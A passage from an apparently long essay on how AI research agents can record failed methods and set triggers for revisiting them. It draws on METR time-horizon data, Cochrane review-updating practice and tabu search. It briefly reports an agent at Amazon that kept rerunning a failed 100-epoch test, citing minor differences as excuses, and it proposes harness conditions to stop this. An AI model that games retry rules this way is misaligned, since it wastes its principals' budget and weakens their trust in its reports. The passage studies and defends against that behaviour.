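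Lee and colleagues' results give this approach some support. In their system, WikiTrace, each lesson links to a summary of the run it came from and to the complete log. WikiTrace instructs the agent to open these if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed run. In one household task, another system's memory included a rule that the agent had finished once an object was next to a lit lamp. The log behind the rule contradicted it, but an agent that saw only the rule followed it and failed.

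In a crafting game, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a valid procedure. An agent with access to the logs found a successful run that had used the procedure, revised the lesson and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no logs followed the lesson and failed. This case is very close to over-deference, although the correction was already recorded, as in Nakayashiki's experiments.

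Access to the logs improved results modestly overall. The average score rose from 87.0 to 90.2, and the agent failed 4.5% of previously solved tasks, down from 6.5%. When all the lessons came from failed runs, that failure rate fell from 9.3% to 7.1% in the crafting game but only from 9.4% to 8.9% in simulated science experiments. Each task cost about 17% more, averaged across the sets of tasks.

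Part of the gain may have come from the instructions rather than the logs, since the agents without logs were not told to check anything. Agents with logs did better even in runs where they never opened one, and they reported using fewer lessons. Being told when to doubt a lesson may have made them more selective. In runs where they did open a log or summary, what they found changed their plan 43% of the time, as judged by a panel of language models that read their reasoning.

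Agents opened past runs in 22% of easy tasks and 44% of hard ones, so readers may not follow a link to the complete log. The short record should therefore include the most important conditions and link to the log for readers who suspect that something is missing.

Logs also have limits as a safeguard. An agent that knows nothing about error-finding might read many useless criticisms without seeing why they matter. For a purely conceptual result, there may be no log, only the text of an argument and the objections its author considered. Researchers also do not record everything. They can easily lose the exact version of a model, the wording of a prompt or the examples they threw away, and any of these could turn out to be decisive.

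A long list of conditions creates the opposite risk, because it would give an agent like Amazon's, which kept retesting 100 epochs, more differences to cite as an excuse for another retest. The sample record therefore separates the conditions of the test from the assumptions behind the claim. Any change in the conditions can prompt an agent to look again, but it should say which assumption the change affects before spending money on a retry. For example, a newer model is not enough reason to repeat the self-criticism test unless it finds errors in its drafts. The old result may have depended on the tested model's inability to do that.

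## Setting triggers for revisiting a failure

A list of assumptions helps only if somebody notices when one of them stops being true. A revisit trigger describes in advance what change to look for. "Revisit when models are better" is a poor trigger because every new model is better at something, and the trigger doesn't specify how much better is enough. A better trigger is "Rerun when a model finds more than half of the errors planted in 200 of its own drafts", because anyone can check whether that has happened.

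The test has to check an assumption in the record. If self-criticism failed because the old model could not recognise its own mistakes, researchers can test that ability directly by planting errors for the new model to find. A mathematics exam would be just as easy to score but might have little to do with that ability.

The harness can run the test whenever developers switch to a new model. It can then add any reopened method to the candidates that agents choose from.

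### Four kinds of trigger

| Kind of trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Test again on a model that finds half of the planted errors | The failure may have had another cause |
| New method that removes an assumption | Test again if a separate tool can find the errors for the model | Somebody has to see that a new paper is relevant |
| Date | Test again in January 2028 | The change may come much earlier, or never |
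| Small rerun at each model release | Try self-criticism on 50 questions with every new model | Costs add up, and small tests are often wrong |

New methods matter most for conceptual work. The sample record of the obfuscated arguments problem could include the trigger "reopen if a debate protocol lets the opponent win without pointing to the false step". Prover-estimator debate would have met that trigger in 2025. "Reopen when someone solves the problem" would have been useless, because researchers would be waiting for the answer they are supposed to look for.

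A date or a small rerun can serve as a trigger even when nobody knows why the method failed. But if an ineffective method has a 5% chance of passing a small test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once when tested on ten model releases. This is another reason to repeat any successful test.

Testing every release is also a lot of work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit METR runs each task six times when it evaluates a new model, for about 1,000 runs in total. Repairs and checks for cheating extend the process to at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases. A team with 1,000 failure records would spend $88,000 per release to rerun each one for four hours with Anthropic's agents.

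### Estimating when a model will meet a trigger

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in 50% of attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the model takes.

Suppose a method needs eight hours of connected work, and it was recorded as failing because models could manage only one-hour tasks. A trigger set at eight hours is then three doublings away. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which gives a wait of 21 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months, which gives 12 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest figure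 as about 3.6 months and attributes it to the news site The Information. At that rate, the wait is about 11 months.

Such an estimate helps a team decide whether to wait. If a suitable model is likely within months, the team can leave the record as it is. If the wait is closer to two years, the team may do better to look for a way to split the method into one-hour steps.

By METR's measure, models have now passed eight hours. Faisal reports that recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives much lower figures for the company's own research. In October, its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A trigger of "50% success on eight-hour tasks" would therefore have reopened the record on METR's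 measure but not on OpenAI's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research.

The test in a trigger should resemble the experiment that failed, because a model's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In a January note, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. At that ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes on work that depends on reading a screen.

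A model's long time horizon on software tasks may be almost irrelevant to conceptual research. METR's November update included a task in which models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. If the recorded reason for rejecting an approach is that models cannot tell a sound argument from a weak one, the trigger for revisiting it should use a test like the philosophy task.

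A trigger can also become impossible to check if its benchmark can't reliably measure newer models. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone waiting for a 32-hour model then had no reliable reading until at least November, when METR released a set with much longer tasks. Corrections can also change whether a trigger has been met. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent results, and the fix lowered some of them by up to 20%. A model listed at nine hours could have dropped to 7.2, back below the trigger.

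A record should therefore name the version of the test and a replacement to use if models outgrow it. Models may well outgrow the new tasks too. METR describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" in the title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Ideas that waited for computing power

Some methods fail because suitable hardware does not exist yet. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and that good ideas can look like failures if they don't suit it.

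Her main example is deep neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which these networks do constantly. Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers had developed for video games and film, turned out to do this multiplication very well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers reported solving the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

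Researchers had written in the early 1980s that neural networks would need hardware that did many calculations in parallel, so they had already identified the assumption to watch. They would still have had to word the trigger carefully. The GPU would not have set off "Try again when someone builds a successful neural-network chip", because it was designed for other uses. It would have set off a trigger based on the cost of the calculation, such as "Try again when multiplying large tables costs a hundredth of what it does now".

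General growth in computing power can be a misleading trigger. Hooker describes capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and other specialised chips, so buying more of those chips might not help much. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer design most language models use, could fall behind if chip makers keep tuning hardware for transformers, even if it is the better approach in the long run. A hardware trigger should measure how efficiently chips run the operation that the method needs.

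Neural networks also lacked convenient software until the 2000s, so cheap hardware alone might not have been enough. If a record lists two obstacles that could each have caused the failure, its trigger should require both to change. Hooker's examples are mostly ideas that eventually succeeded, and she acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have worked on different hardware.

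### One change, many records

A team can avoid most of the work of checking triggers if it indexes its records by assumption. The harness then tests each assumption once per model and looks up every record that depends on it. The table shows four invented records after a new model passes the test for finding errors in its own drafts.

| Recorded dead end | Reason for the failure | What happens now |
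|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism before replying | The model could not find its errors | Reopen for review |
| Asking a model to check its own safety report | The model could not find its errors | Reopen for review |
| Self-criticism at every step of a long task | The model could not find its errors, and the runs exceeded the time limit | Stay closed until the time limit also changes |
| More training on public examples of honest answers | Too few examples | No effect |

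Suppose a database holds 1,000 records of failures that rest on 40 assumptions, and in 50 of them the recorded cause is the model's inability to find errors. The harness runs 40 tests on each new model, one per assumption, instead of 1,000. When a model passes the error-finding test, researchers need to revisit only those 50 records.

This works only if everyone describes an assumption in the same way. If one curator writes "cannot find errors" and another writes "poor self-verification", a search for the first phrase will miss the second curator's records. A shared list of assumptions, each with its own identifier, would prevent this.

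A wrong diagnosis would also affect many records at once. A team could retry the five methods that are easiest to retest before the rest of the 50. If half of the 50 methods now worked and each test detected a working method 70% of the time, there would be about a 12% chance that all five retries failed. Five failures would suggest that the inability to find errors was not the obstacle, or not the only one.

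### How medicine decides when to update a review

Doctors face a similar problem with systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a medical question. A review can go out of date as new studies appear, but updating one takes a lot of work. Cochrane, which has published more than 6,000 reviews, first aimed to update them whenever new evidence appeared, later every two years, and then according to need and priority.

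Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, set out a procedure with three steps.

1. Check whether the question still matters, whether people use the review, and whether its methods were sound. Reviewers are unlikely to update a Cochrane review of amalgam fillings, for example, because dentists use amalgam less and less. If the methods were poor, it may be better to start again with a new plan.
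2. Look for new studies, new methods and new information about the old studies. One quick approach bases its search on the three largest and three most recent trials in the review.
3. Judge whether the new material would change the findings or their credibility enough to justify the work.

The reviewers then report the review's status and the reason for it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, for instance, decides whether to update a review, archive it or keep watching for new evidence.

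Sometimes a better analysis is enough reason to revisit a failure. A Cochrane review found "no significant difference" in malaria between people who took iron supplements and those who took a placebo. An update that formally rated the certainty of the evidence concluded with high confidence that iron does not cause extra cases. Researchers could likewise reanalyse a failed alignment experiment to find out whether it ruled out a useful effect or was too small to detect one.

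A well-supported result can also come into doubt under new conditions. Doctors thought trials had settled that giving steroids to women in premature labour helped their babies. But in 2015, a large trial in low- and middle-income countries found that promoting the treatment increased newborn deaths.

The same order of steps suits failure records because it puts the easy checks before the hardest one. An agent can ask whether anybody still needs the method, then whether a listed assumption has changed, and only then whether a retry is worth the effort. The third step applies the retry rule from decision theory to the few failures that remain.

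Garner and colleagues also warn that "Mechanical rules appear unworkable" and leave the decision to judgement in each case. Their warning counts against a harness that automatically starts an experiment when a model passes a test. It counts less against one that starts a review, particularly since an agent can review a record in minutes.

### Keeping triggers from becoming excuses

An agent that is inclined to repeat failures, like Amazon's, could use triggers as an excuse. The harness can guard against this by refusing a retry unless the agent meets four conditions:

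- It names the condition that has changed and the assumption in the record that the change affects.
- It gives evidence of the change, preferably from a test that another program ran.
- It accepts a limit on what the retry may cost.
- It agrees to update the record afterwards, whatever the result.

Medical researchers have used this kind of rule. In *Diagnostic Utility of Non-invasive Tests for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, an existing review qualified for an update only if it was of at least moderate quality, a short search had looked for new studies, and the new findings would change the review's conclusion or credibility. *Exploring perspectives of interest-holders on the use of health and genomic data* justified updating an earlier review partly by naming two changed conditions, data sharing during the COVID-19 pandemic and the growing use of AI.

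If Amazon's agent had retested 100 epochs on the larger dataset under these conditions and failed again, the updated record would have covered both datasets, and the agent could not have cited the same change a second time.

The spending limit must still allow a useful test. In the earlier example, an approach with an outdated-looking record had a 13.5% chance of working. A failed retry lowers that to about 4.5% if the test misses a working approach 30% of the time, but only to about 10% if it misses one 70% of the time. If the limit allows only the weaker test, the agent should record a failed retry as inconclusive. Otherwise, a series of weak retries could make the recorded failure look much better supported than it is.

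These conditions will also block some retries that would have succeeded. An agent can't name a changed condition if the original researcher never realised it mattered.

### Bans that expire

Tabu search, a method for planning problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, deals with this by making its bans temporary. Suppose a program is trying to shorten the routes of several delivery vans by moving customers from one van to another. The simple version described in *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) works as follows.

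1. Start with any plan and save it as the best so far.
2. Compare the possible changes and make the best one that is not under a ban, even if it makes the plan worse.
3. If the new plan beats the best so far, save it.
4. Ban the reverse of that change for a fixed number of steps, and drop the oldest ban once it has run its course.
5. Repeat until the program reaches a set number of steps, either in total or since the last improvement.

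Accepting a worse plan lets the program move on when no single change would help, and the ban keeps it from immediately returning to the plan it left. If every possible change is banned, the program lifts the oldest bans first. In early applications, Glover found that bans of 5 to 12 steps worked well, though finding the shortest tour of a set of cities required longer bans. On four hard problems of that kind, 59 of 64 runs beat the best tours previously reported.

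According to Gendreau's *An Introduction to Tabu Search*, almost every version of the method also ignores a ban if the change would produce a better plan than any found so far. Without such exceptions, bans can block attractive changes or bring the search to a standstill.

A ban can also be too narrow or too broad. After the program moves a customer from van 1 to van 2, it could ban moving that customer directly back, ban any return to van 1, or ban moving the customer at all. Gendreau notes that the narrowest ban may let the program repeat a cycle in which the customer returns to van 1 through a third van, while broader bans restrict the search more. Recording that "self-criticism does not help" is like imposing the broadest ban when the evidence may support only the narrowest.

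A failure record could expire after a set number of model releases. Releases are a better measure than months, because little may change in a year if every agent uses the same model. Expiry would return the failed method to the list of candidates without requiring a retry.

The exception for a new best result is harder to copy. A routing program can calculate the length of a forbidden route before choosing it, but a research agent usually has to run an experiment to find out how well a method works. The closest equivalent is the small rerun, after which the method returns to full consideration if it beats the current best method on the same test.

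### Reserving runs for retries

Glover also describes a version of tabu search that chooses changes partly at random. If every change always has at least a small chance of being chosen, and a series of changes can lead from any plan to any other, the program is certain to reach the best plan eventually, though it may take an extremely long time. He calls this randomness an "escape hatch" for cases where the program keeps making wrong moves and has no reliable knowledge to correct them.

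A research team could get a similar safeguard by reserving a fixed share of its runs for retrying recorded dead ends, whether or not their triggers have been met. The harness should choose the records at random. If agents chose, they would probably pick methods they already considered promising, and a hundred copies of one model might all pick the same method.

Suppose a team makes 2,000 four-hour runs a year and reserves 5% of them for retrying failed methods. The 100 retries would cost $8,800 in total. If three of the 100 methods now work, and the tests have the error rates assumed earlier, about two of the three will pass, along with about five methods that do not work. Repeating the test on all seven would cost about $600 and leave one or two real successes and, most of the time, no false ones. Each confirmed success would cost about $6,400 on average. The team can raise or lower the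 share of runs it reserves depending on whether a success is worth more than that.

Random retries also show whether the triggers work. If methods reopened by a trigger succeed 15% of the time and randomly chosen ones succeed 3% of the time, the team is reopening the right records. If the two rates are about the same, the team is watching for the wrong changes.

An unexpected success suggests that the record of the earlier failure left out an assumption. If self-criticism worked on a new model although nobody had listed the ability to find errors as a condition, researchers could compare the old and new drafts, add the missing assumption to the index, and look for other records that depend on it.

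At 100 retries a year, a team would need ten years to cover 1,000 records. It could learn more from each retry by grouping records that share an assumption and drawing at least one from every group, since a success is a reason to look at the rest of that group. It would have to exclude very expensive experiments from the draw. Rejected arguments need expert attention, which is scarce, so a team could reserve a few hours of reading each month and choose the arguments by the same random method.
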